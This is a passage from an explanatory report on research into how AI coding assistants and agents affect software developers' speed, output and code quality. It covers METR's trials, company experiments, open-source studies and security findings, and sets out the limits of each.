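Other developers joined the study but held back some of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they did this because they did not want to do those tasks without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

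To see how this affects the result, suppose Marta has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With an agent, six of them would take 95 minutes and the other four would take 50. For all ten, the time with AI as a share of the time without it would be:

(6 × 95 + 4 × 50) / (10 × 100) = 0.77

Suppose an engineer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save her 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, or 23% overall. She doesn't want to risk having to do those four by hand, so she submits only the six to a trial that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI. The trial finds a saving of 5%, which is correct for the tasks she submitted but far too low for her work as a whole. If a colleague rightly expects AI to halve all of his work and stays out of the trial, the estimate will fall even further short of the team's true saving.

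Some developers also dropped tasks after learning that they could not use AI for them, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. If developers drop the tasks that would take longest without AI, working without it will look faster than it is.

For these reasons, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that the true gain could be much higher among the people and tasks missing from its data. It notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the error, but those developers may be the most active users of AI. Based on conversations with participants, METR also believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

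Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who ran several agents had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they worked on something else while the agents ran. Some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they chose to do, differed with and without AI, so the two sets of tasks did not always produce equivalent work.

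METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to accept a period without AI. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop them from holding back the ones they least want to do by hand, but the experiment would no longer test real work that developers chose themselves. Having each developer use AI for all of their tasks or for none would make them less selective about which tasks they submit, but it would put off even more AI enthusiasts and make a real effect harder to detect.

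### Can engineers tell which tasks AI will speed up?

METR's argument that its estimate is too low holds only if AI would have helped more with the missing tasks than with the others. Developers held those tasks back because they expected AI to help a great deal with them. The first trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about AI's average effect, but they may still be able to tell which tasks it helps with most.

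There is some evidence that developers can tell which tasks are better suited to AI. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues divided the issues into three groups by how much time developers expected AI to save. The greater the expected saving, the smaller the slowdown, and AI did not slow developers down in the top group, where they had forecast savings of about a third or more. However, they greatly overestimated the savings in all three groups.

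A reanalysis of the later experiment, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), is consistent with this finding. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least 60 minutes, compared with 5% on the other tasks and 6% overall.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. TFD settled on the 60-minute cut-off after some experimenting, partly because higher cut-offs seemed to produce larger differences, and reports no intervals. The measure also mixes task size with the benefit of AI. A task forecast to take ten hours without AI and nine with it counts as a large saving, although the saving is only 10%, while one forecast to fall from 60 minutes to ten, a saving of 83%, does not. Long tasks may have benefited more for reasons unrelated to the developers' judgement.

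Even if the ranking is right, the forecasts were probably too high again. Saving 60 minutes on a three-hour task is a 33% reduction, well above the 12% that TFD found. A one-hour saving would be 12% or less only on tasks of more than eight hours.

TFD also roughly estimates how much the missing work might matter. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that their results would have been near the top of the range in the experiment, where the best individual result was a time saving of about 25%. This raises the overall time saving from 6% to 20%, a 1.25x speedup. The assumptions are meant to give a high figure, not a best guess.

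The true figure could be higher, because the missing tasks may be unlike any of those in the data. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two, as one developer described, would save 90% of the time. The experiment can't show how common such tasks are or whether the developer's estimate was right. These selection effects therefore don't confirm the tripling of speed that METR's survey respondents reported in early 2026, but they mean the experiment can't rule it out for some people.

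### Attitudes and timed tasks at SAP

A smaller study recorded developers' attitudes before timing them. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) followed 22 developers at the software company SAP for four days. Beforehand, the developers rated their agreement with statements about AI on a five-point scale. Agreement averaged 4.5 that AI is useful for monotonous tasks, 4.3 that it increases their productivity, and only 3.6 that it improves the quality of their work. Five developers disagreed with the statement about quality.

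These are general attitudes, mostly based on past use, and nobody made a prediction in minutes. The study can therefore show whether a favourable view of AI matched the later results, but not how far off a forecast was.

On the first and last days, each developer did six tasks, including coding, debugging, writing tests and summarising. Half the developers worked without Copilot on the first day, and all of them had it on the last. Copilot could suggest code as they typed or answer questions in a chat window, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It also had an agent mode, but the default setting only answered questions.

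Developers took significantly less time on tasks when they used only Copilot's suggestions or only its chat. When they used both on the same task, they took about as long as without Copilot. Frequent prompting also reduced or reversed the savings. The developers' belief that AI makes them more productive therefore held only for some ways of using it.

The cause is less clear, because developers chose how to use Copilot. A difficult task may take longer and also lead a developer to try the suggestions, give up and turn to the chat. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues recognise that developers may have switched because their first choice wasn't working, but also think switching itself takes mental effort. They advise developers to choose one method at the start, which would be worth testing by assigning the methods at random.

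Between the two sessions, the developers kept a diary of 445 everyday tasks. They used AI for 120 of these and for more than half of the development work. They said AI had been helpful in 88% of the development tasks where they used it. Yet they did not rate themselves as significantly more productive on development tasks with AI than on those without it (3.9 compared with 3.7), and they found the tasks with AI more mentally demanding.

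The developers may have saved AI for harder work, where an average rating would be a good result. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think this less likely, because participants said they mostly used AI for routine tasks. The researchers suspect that the extra effort went into instructing the AI and checking its answers. The diary records opinions rather than timings of comparable tasks, but it suggests that the same people can be more positive about AI in general than about the tasks they have just finished with it.

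## What do workplace experiments and company records show about output?

A timed trial measures how long a chosen task takes, not how much more an engineer finishes with AI in a month that also includes meetings, interruptions and unplanned work. To measure that, researchers count what engineers add to their companies' code over months of ordinary work.

### What the counts capture

Researchers mostly count lines of code, commits and pull requests. Some also count releases, the numbered versions of a program that a team packages for its users.

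AI can inflate line counts by writing wordier code, and an agent may inflate commit counts by committing after every small step. Counts of opened pull requests include work that nobody accepts. Cursor, which sells a code editor, reports that projects merged between 59% and 67% of the pull requests its cloud agents opened in June 2026. Maintainers merged 83.8% of a sample of 567 pull requests generated by Claude Code, according to *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025).

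Even the number of merged pull requests can be a misleading measure of productivity. Many may add small conveniences that nobody would have built without AI, and a company's total can rise because its designers have started writing code, even if its engineers are no more productive. Counts can also miss useful work, such as talking a customer out of an unnecessary feature. The review *Vibe Coding* lists confusing output volume with productivity as one of six patterns that explain why studies of AI coding disagree.

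### Copilot at three companies, 2022–2023

The largest body of randomised evidence is on GitHub Copilot from when it only completed code. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments that Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had run to decide whether to adopt Copilot. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

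Microsoft and Accenture each gave Copilot to a random group of developers. Microsoft withheld it from the rest for eight months, and Accenture for five. The manufacturer invited everyone to use it, in random order, over about six weeks. Cui and colleagues compared the number of pull requests that developers completed each week. The intervals in the table are calculated from the standard errors they report.

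| Company | Developers | Start | Change in pull requests among users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 | 27% more | 2% to 53% more |
| Accenture | 320 | July 2023 | 18% more | 19% less to 55% more |
| Manufacturer | 3,054 | September 2023 | 54% more | 30% less to 138% more |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | | 26% more | 6% to 46% more |

Only Microsoft's result is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, and it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the weight in the combined figure. Accenture also started another experiment but abandoned it when layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including that experiment's very uncertain result, 39% fewer pull requests, lowers the combined gain to 21%.

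The intervals are wide partly because many developers didn't take up the offer of Copilot. Only 8.5% of those invited at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, before the release of ChatGPT. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but by April so many people in the control group wanted Copilot that Microsoft ended the experiment early. At all three companies, about 30–40% of developers never tried Copilot.

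To estimate the effect on people who did use Copilot, Cui and colleagues divided the effect of being offered it by the difference in take-up between the groups. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests, and the published figures imply an average difference in take-up of about 18 percentage points:

effect of use = effect of offer / difference in take-up = 3.9% / 0.176 ≈ 22%

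The division enlarges the error by the same factor as the effect, so the interval for this estimate runs from 21% less to 65% more. Cui and colleagues got a more precise estimate of 27% for Microsoft by using a longer period and giving more weight to the weeks when take-up differed most.

The 26% figure therefore applies to developers who take up a tool when their employer offers it. A manager who handed out licences in 2022 would have seen a much smaller change across the whole staff. At Microsoft and Accenture together, offering the tool was associated with a 4.7% increase in pull requests, which could easily be due to chance.

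Newer and more junior staff at Microsoft seemed to gain most. Developers who had worked there for less than the median time (between two and four years) completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, compared with 13% more for the others. The increase was 40% for junior grades and 7% for senior grades. Neither difference between groups is statistically significant. Long-serving developers were also more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it, which would make their gain look smaller.

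The 26% gain that Cui and colleagues found is far below the 126% gain in speed that Peng and colleagues found when freelancers used Copilot, the same tool, to write a small web server. Developers spend only part of their week writing new code, and Copilot is less suited to some of that code.

### Coding agents and merged pull requests

Studies of coding agents mostly follow people or organisations that chose to use the tools. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened when the Cursor editor made its agent the default. Cursor's *The productivity impact of coding agents* reports that companies merged 39% more pull requests after the change. According to the technology news site LeadDev, Sarkar compared 24 organisations with eight others and found no significant rise in the share of changes that teams later undid.

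With only eight organisations for comparison, one unusual company could shift the result considerably. Companies that adopt a new editor early may also be growing faster than others. The 39% is not purely a gain among engineers, who made up only 76% of the agent's users, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. More experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more of the agent's work. Experience may therefore be more of an advantage with agents than it was with code completion.

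A later and much larger study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where the researchers work, from January to April 2026. The engineers could use Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two coding agents used from the command line. Those who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have without it, and the gain lasted all four months.

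These engineers already had Copilot in their editors, including an agent mode, so the 24% gain is what the new agents added to existing AI tools. The gain over having no AI at all may be larger. However, engineers were not randomly assigned to use the agents. Those who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. The odds were more than three times as high where over a quarter of the people under the same senior manager were already using it.

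The benefit was smaller in open-source projects where developers already had AI. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied GitHub projects that began receiving pull requests from agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. They matched each project with similar ones that had not adopted agents and compared monthly activity.

| Projects | Matched projects | Commits | Lines added |
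|---|---|---|---|
| 401 with no sign of earlier AI tools | 606 | 36% more | 77% more |
| 117 already using AI code editors | 73 | 3% more | 6% fewer |

The 3% estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 14% fewer commits to 23% more. Agarwal and colleagues could detect a project's earlier use of AI only if someone had left a configuration file, so they may have missed it in some of the 401 projects. They also included only projects with at least ten agent-written pull requests, which leaves out those that tried an agent and gave up. This probably makes agents look more productive than they would be for a typical adopter.

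Microsoft's result suggests that agents can increase output even where other AI tools are in use. The two studies differ in too many ways to explain the gap between their results. Microsoft's engineers had models from early 2026, and the researchers tracked each person's work across all projects, whereas Agarwal and colleagues would miss any extra work a developer did on another project.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies that had direct records of who used AI. The gains in merged pull requests ranged from a few percent to more than 60%, mostly for tools built into editors. In randomised field experiments, some researchers found a significant gain and others found none.

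### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) give the clearest evidence that output counts overstate useful output. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured the same people's work at several stages, from lines of code to releases.

The study compared each adopter with a matched developer who never adopted the tool, using that developer's records from exactly one year earlier because anyone in the same year might have been using AI privately. The next table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The interactive agents are tools such as Claude Code, which work alongside a developer.

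| Weekly count | Code completion, 2022 | Interactive agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% more | 741% more |
| Files changed | 51% more | 187% more |
| Commits | 36% more | 109% more |
| Pull requests | 11% more | 65% more |
| Projects worked on | 14% more | 26% more |
| Releases | 10% more | 20% more |

With agents, developers produced more than eight times as many lines of code but only a fifth more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. A value that far below 1 means that one is a poor replacement for the other, so extra code adds little without more human work.

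Counting releases may understate the gain, because a team that publishes a new version every month may keep to that schedule and put more into each version. The estimate also covers only developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted AI. But data from app stores are consistent with this estimate. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 on Apple's App Store and in Google's store for Chrome extensions, but total use of newly launched apps has not risen in either store or in the two others the researchers examined. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

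The percentages average each developer's individual change, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time professional. The least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits with interactive agents, but from a base of about 0.4 a week, which is less than one extra commit a week. The most active quarter made 62% more from a base of about 21, or roughly 13 extra a week. The 62% figure is probably more relevant to employers.

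Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To check, Demirer and colleagues examined two products that do not write code. A paid GitHub subscription without AI features showed no lasting effect after a brief spike, but developers who adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, still made 23% more commits months later. Docker may itself be useful, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that the timing of adoption could explain. That is much smaller than the 109% for agents, but about the same as the 24% gain in pull requests at Microsoft. Although commits and pull requests are different measures, the similarity is a reason not to attribute the whole Microsoft gain to agents.

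### Time savings in agents' own records

METR used the transcripts that Claude Code saves of each session to estimate that seven of its staff would have needed about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. To calculate the time they had spent, METR added up the ten-minute windows in which a person had typed at least one message to an agent. Each window counted once, even if several agents were running. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, ignoring failed and abandoned work.

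The resulting time savings factors apply only to the tasks people gave to the agent. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding four times as fast with AI and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of eight, an overall factor of 2.5x.

The estimated time saved can still exceed the gain in value, because people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. One METR employee said that about 3.5 of eight pull requests were work of this kind, and that they accounted for 47% of the time all eight would have taken without AI. METR's staff also specialise, so they would probably have done their usual work faster than the general engineer assumed in the model's estimates.

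The model's time estimates were probably too high as well. When METR compared them with 34 human estimates, the two typically differed by a factor of two or three, and the model's was usually longer. Several staff members also estimated their own time savings over a few days, and every answer was below the method's central estimate. The recorded time spent may be too low, since 20 minutes of reading an agent's code without typing can go uncounted.

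For these reasons, METR treats the factor as an upper bound on the productivity multiplier. The bound is "soft" because the transcripts leave out other uses of AI, such as chat, where the time savings could in principle be greater. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may save more time, but the extra tasks may also be less valuable.

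### A company where survey and records agree

Shabib's master's thesis at Ankara University, *The Impact of AI-Powered Development Agents on Software Developer Productivity* (2026), compared engineers' opinions with company records at one mid-sized software company. About 100 engineers received a questionnaire, and 54 users of AI tools answered it. On average, they rated their productivity gains at 3.63 out of 5, where 3 was neutral.

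Shabib also took five teams' data from Jira, the company's issue tracker, for the seven months before and the seven months after they adopted AI in August 2025.

| Team | Issues resolved per month before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 56.1 | 71.3 | 27% more |
| Beta | 39.0 | 41.7 | 7% more |
| Gamma | 55.6 | 63.4 | 14% more |
| Delta | 49.7 | 47.9 | 4% fewer |
| Epsilon | 34.4 | 50.7 | 47% more |
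| Average | 47.0 | 55.0 | 17% more |

The typical issue also took less time from creation to resolution. The records and the survey answers both point to a moderate improvement, but only the direction can be compared, because a rating of 3.63 can't be converted into issues per month. The thesis breaks the survey answers down only by role and experience, so it can't show whether the engineers on Epsilon noticed a bigger gain than those on Delta.

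The records don't show that AI caused the increase. There was no comparison group of teams without AI, and some teams changed their members or priorities during those 14 months. Epsilon accounts for about 40% of the total increase, and the number of issues in its records rose from 255 to 582, so it may simply have had more work to do. Together, the other four teams resolved 12% more issues.

Shabib cites research by Stray and colleagues (2026) at a government IT agency, where developers thought AI had helped them but objective measures stayed about the same.

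### Engineers' estimates beside the records

The next table gives engineers' estimates and the recorded changes as multipliers. The figures for Demirer and colleagues are for developers who use code completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

| Source | Date of data | What it refers to | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | Early 2026 | Speed, median estimate | 3x |
| METR's survey | Early 2026 | Value of work, median estimates | 1.4x to 2x |
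| Giray and colleagues | 2025 | Speed on activities where people use AI, average estimate | 1.9x |
| BNY Mellon's survey | Published 2026 | Whole week, answer of about 60% of engineers | Below 1.03x |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–2023 | Pull requests | 1.26x |
| Sarkar | 2025 | Merged pull requests | 1.39x |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | 2026 | Merged pull requests, on top of earlier AI tools | 1.24x |
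| Demirer and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Commits | 2.8x |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Releases | 1.3x |
| Shabib | 2025–2026 | Issues resolved | 1.17x |

The engineers' highest estimates are well above the gains companies have recorded in merged pull requests. Some of the difference disappears if engineers mean how much faster they code, rather than how much faster they do all their work. Suppose an engineer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing, testing and debugging code, and AI makes her three times as fast at it. That work then takes 4 hours and her whole week's work takes 32, so in 40 hours she can do 1.25 times as much as before. She could truthfully report a 3x speedup while her employer sees about 25% more pull requests.

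That explanation doesn't apply to the estimates of value, which were supposed to cover all of a person's work. They are easier to reconcile with the records if the gains from successive generations of tools compound. Multiplying the gain from code completion in 2022–2023 by the gain from Microsoft's agents in 2026 gives 1.26 × 1.24 ≈ 1.56x, near the lower end of the range from METR's survey. This comparison is rough because the two results come from different people and periods, and neither measures value.

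METR's respondents also used agents more than most engineers do, so their actual gains may have been larger than average. But they expected a value multiplier of 2.5x by March 2027, and none of the company studies found a gain close to that, even in the number of merged pull requests.

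## Does code quality improve as engineers expect?

Most engineers who use AI tools believe their code has improved, although quality ranks below speed among the gains they report. *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Looi, 2026) surveyed 147 professional developers, recruited by email and social media, in October and November 2025. About 74% reported better code quality.

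Developers who reported saving more time also tended to report better code, and Looi concludes that they see no trade-off between speed and quality. But the link is weak, with perceived quality correlating at 0.36 with time saved on testing and 0.19 with time saved on coding. At 0.19, each measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, and a general liking for AI could produce a link that small.

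Looi also sorted the developers into three groups. The 53 "pragmatists" rated quality 3.4 on average, compared with 3.7 among the "cautious" and 4.7 among the "enthusiasts". But the pragmatists were as keen as the enthusiasts to use AI more, so better code was probably not their main reason.

Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 59% of respondents to DORA's 2025 survey said AI had a positive influence on code quality, and more than 80% said it had enhanced their productivity.

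Developers were less positive in a 2026 survey by the software company Sonar. Of the more than 1,100 professional developers surveyed, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code. Full trust is a demanding standard, since most teams review their colleagues' code too. Ratings for particular tasks are more informative. Among developers who used AI to write new code, 55% found it very or extremely effective, compared with 43% for refactoring and 74% for documentation.

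Sonar sells tools that check code, so it benefits from doubts about AI. It also reports that users of its product were 44% less likely to suffer outages caused by AI-generated code, but companies that buy such a tool may already have been more careful.

### Five ways to measure quality

Correct code can still be insecure or hard to change, so researchers measure several kinds of quality, and each measure misses some problems.

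| Quality | Common measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Few defects | Bug fixes and reverts (undone changes) after the merge | Faults that nobody has found yet |
| Security | Attacks on the finished program, or a search for risky patterns | Flaws that no attack or pattern covers |
| Low complexity and duplication | Automatic counts of branches, nesting and repeated blocks | Whether people actually find the code hard to follow |
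| Few revisions in review | Changes that reviewers request before the merge | Problems that a hurried reviewer overlooks |
| Ease of change | Time another developer needs to extend the code | Trouble that builds up over many changes |

Automatic counts take little effort to collect, so most large studies rely on them. One common tool, Sonar's SonarQube, scans a project and warns about likely bugs, security problems and code that is hard to maintain, though some of the warnings are false alarms.

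Ease of change is closest to what engineers mean by maintainability, but measuring it properly requires a second developer to change the code, and few researchers have done this.

### Handing the code to someone else

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for another person to extend. Between October 2024 and January 2025, 151 people, 95% of them professional developers, each completed one of two tasks on a small Java web application for finding recipes.

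In the first phase, participants added a feature to the application. They produced 39 working solutions with AI, mostly using Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and 37 without it. The median time was 31% shorter with AI. But Borg and colleagues had filled the AI group with people who preferred to use AI, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools.

In the second phase, a randomised trial, new participants each received one of the finished solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. Forty built on code written with AI and 35 on code written without it.

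| Result of the second phase | Code first written with AI | Code first written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 37 minutes less (90 less to 38 more) |
| Mean CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.05 higher (0.03 lower to 0.12 higher) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | None (1 point lower to 1 point higher) |
| Mean perceived productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.1 lower (0.4 lower to 0.1 higher) |

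None of these differences is statistically significant. CodeHealth is an automatic score that falls when a file contains patterns known to make code hard to understand, such as deeply nested conditions. Borg works at CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth.

The trial was too small to show that AI makes no difference. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect. The interval includes both a saving of 37 minutes out of 173, which would matter to a company, and a loss of 38 minutes. The times are also imprecise, because about half of all participants took breaks and most of those later estimated their working time to the nearest half hour.

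The evidence on quality is more precise. The interval for CodeHealth, which is scored on a ten-point scale, rules out all but a very small change in either direction. A separate statistical model found a slight advantage, about 0.1 points, for code from habitual AI users.

Results for specific types of flaw were mixed. Among people who extended code written with AI, 55% made an already complicated method worse, usually by adding one more branch, compared with 31% of those who extended code written without it. But they were also more likely to remove such a method (20% compared with 9%). With so many types of flaw to compare, some differences would appear by chance.

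CodeHealth also doesn't measure how much code there is. The score is an average across files, so a program can grow to several times its size and keep a good score. In the first phase, four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500 lines. Roughly 90% of the added lines were comments, tests and a styling library, and the finished application had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the phase.

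The trial covered one change to a small program and counted only solutions that passed the acceptance tests. It also predates the widespread use of agents.

### Cursor in open-source projects

The results are less reassuring over longer periods and with more autonomous tools. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They identified adopters by a configuration file that tells Cursor how to behave. They matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file and tracked both groups monthly until August 2025.

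Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose the warnings in a project rise from 100 to 150 after it adopts Cursor, while those in a similar project rise from 100 to 120 over the same months. Some of the increase would presumably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is:

(150 / 100) / (120 / 100) − 1 = 25% more warnings

The estimate is right only if the two projects would have developed similarly without Cursor. Nobody can observe that directly, but He and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar paths before adoption. The next table gives the average effects after adoption, with intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

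| Monthly measure | Change with Cursor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 3% more | 6% fewer to 12% more |
| Lines added | 29% more | 4% to 58% more |
| SonarQube warnings | 30% more | 18% to 44% more |
| Code complexity | 42% more | 27% to 57% more |
| Share of duplicated lines | 7% higher | 2% lower to 17% higher |

The gains in speed were temporary, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and after that He and colleagues found no significant gain in commits or lines added.

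Warnings and complexity are totals for a whole project, so they tend to rise as it grows. In a second analysis that accounted for the amount of code, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Most of the increase in both therefore seems to come from producing more code, and only a small part from code that is more complex for its size.

He and colleagues also found that complexity and warnings slow down later work. They estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel the extra output from Cursor, but it rose by 42%. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Output did stay higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration file.

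The projects were mostly small. Half had no more than three contributors, so there may have been nobody to review the code. A company with compulsory reviews might avoid some of the accumulation. The configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor. The timing of adoption may explain part of the effect, as it might in the studies of output. The comparison projects could use Copilot or ChatGPT, so the results show what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time.

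The trial by Borg and colleagues and the study of Cursor are compatible. A piece of code written with AI can be about as easy to extend as any other, even though a project becomes harder to maintain when it takes in much more of this code.

### Defects in code from agents

There is little evidence that agents' pull requests contain more defects than human ones. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 4,027 by people, all from public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. The study followed the merged ones for 90 days. Developers reverted 11.5% of the human changes, compared with 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, Cognition's agent. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

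These rates may reflect the tasks as much as the quality of the code. If developers gave Codex small, well-defined jobs, less could go wrong. Kraishan also detected reverts from the messages on later commits to the file each pull request changed most, so some of those reverts may have undone someone else's work. The agents studied are also now more than a year old.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) uses broader data, a census of 180 million code repositories. For more than 60 million commits in which people fixed bugs, it identifies who had last changed the file before the fix. If agents caused more than their share of bugs, their commits should precede these fixes more often than their share of all commits would predict. They did so less often, at 0.33 times the expected rate for Claude Code and 0.56 times for Aider, an open-source agent.

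However, the last person to change a file did not necessarily cause the bug. The measure also leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves, which may be common where agents do much of the work. In 18 of 20 projects that adopted Claude Code, bug fixes became a larger share of commits. This could mean that the projects had more bugs, or that developers had more time to fix old ones.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Rahman and Shihab that found developers changed agents' code less often than human code. When they did change agents' code, they were more often correcting it than adapting it to a new need. The lower rate of change is also hard to interpret, because the untouched code may be excellent or may simply be unused.

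Revisions made before a merge are also hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from Devin and Copilot had more commits than other agents' and suggests that developers may have had to revise the code. Kraishan found that Copilot's pull requests drew the most change requests, an average of 0.43 each, but had no comparable data for pull requests written by people.

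### Security flaws and where they come from

Security has the longest record of bad results. Kraishan reports that in an early test of Copilot by Pearce and colleagues, roughly 40% of completions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-generated code, describes a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Other early user studies disagreed about whether assistants made code less secure.

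More recent tests check whether code is safe as well as whether it works. In BaxBench, AI builds the server side of web applications, and each program is tested first for whether it does its job and then for whether it withstands attacks. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked. An engineer who checks only whether a program works would count these vulnerable programs as successes.

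The newest evidence concerns agents that engineers were using in late 2026. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents copy flaws from the code around them. The researchers took real C and C++ projects, removed code at a spot where a memory flaw had once existed, and asked an agent to fill the gap. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check and one in which it did not. The researchers then attacked the resulting code.

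One study tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3. Every agent wrote less secure code in insecure surroundings, with an average gap of 35.4% in the share of secure solutions. The effect was much smaller when three of the agents built new web applications next to existing ones. Insecure neighbouring applications reduced the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 3.4% compared with no neighbouring applications, while secure ones increased it.

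Telling the agents to be careful about existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. A separate review by the same agent might therefore catch many of these mistakes before a person sees them.

Sun and colleagues chose places where a dangerous mistake was known to be possible, so their figures don't show how often agents introduce flaws in ordinary work. They also compared agents surrounded by good code with agents surrounded by bad code, rather than with people, who also copy from neighbouring code. In Kraishan's older data, simple signs of risk, such as passwords written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was more than nine times as long as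 a human one.

The results from Sun and colleagues suggest that two engineers can use the same agent and reach opposite opinions of it, depending on the state of their projects. The agent has good examples to follow in a well-kept project, but it may repeat old mistakes in a neglected one faster than anyone can correct them.

### How engineers check the code

Engineers can judge the quality of AI-generated code only as well as they check it. In Sonar's survey, 48% of respondents said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it, and 38% said reviewing it takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code. Respondents estimated that 42% of the code they commit is AI-generated or AI-assisted and expect this to reach 65% by 2027, so the amount to check will grow if they are right.

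Developers often check AI's code by running it. In the survey of developers in Bangladesh by Latif and colleagues, only 25% said they read every line thoroughly before running AI's code. All but one of the 116 had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. That alone is not very informative, because almost any programmer could say the same of a colleague's code, but those who read more carefully reported such bugs less often (a correlation of −0.53).

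Scientists who write code work in much the same way. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analysed 527 written accounts from 2025, each about a single task. Over half mentioned running the code, but few mentioned automated tests or review by another person. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more.

The measurements look worst for problems that running a program does not reveal, such as a missing safety check or a structure that will make later changes harder. Running the program only shows whether it works in the cases the engineer tried.

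A survey in Finland should add detail on how professionals decide what to check. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey, which collected 163 responses between December 2025 and February 2026. The researchers asked how and when people check generated code, whether they check it differently from human code, and how their trust has changed. They plan to publish the answers separately, so the survey does not yet show which checks are most common.

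Määttä and colleagues will then conduct 20 to 50 interviews, repeatedly asking "why". For instance, an engineer who refuses to let AI review AI-written code might first say that she would lose track of the code and then, when asked why that matters, that it would offend her sense of professional integrity. Such answers could help predict which checks engineers will give up as the tools improve. The researchers start from an earlier list of ways programmers checked Copilot's code: reading it, running or testing it, using automatic analysis, looking up documentation, and judging at a glance whether it looks right.

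### Different qualities and different time spans

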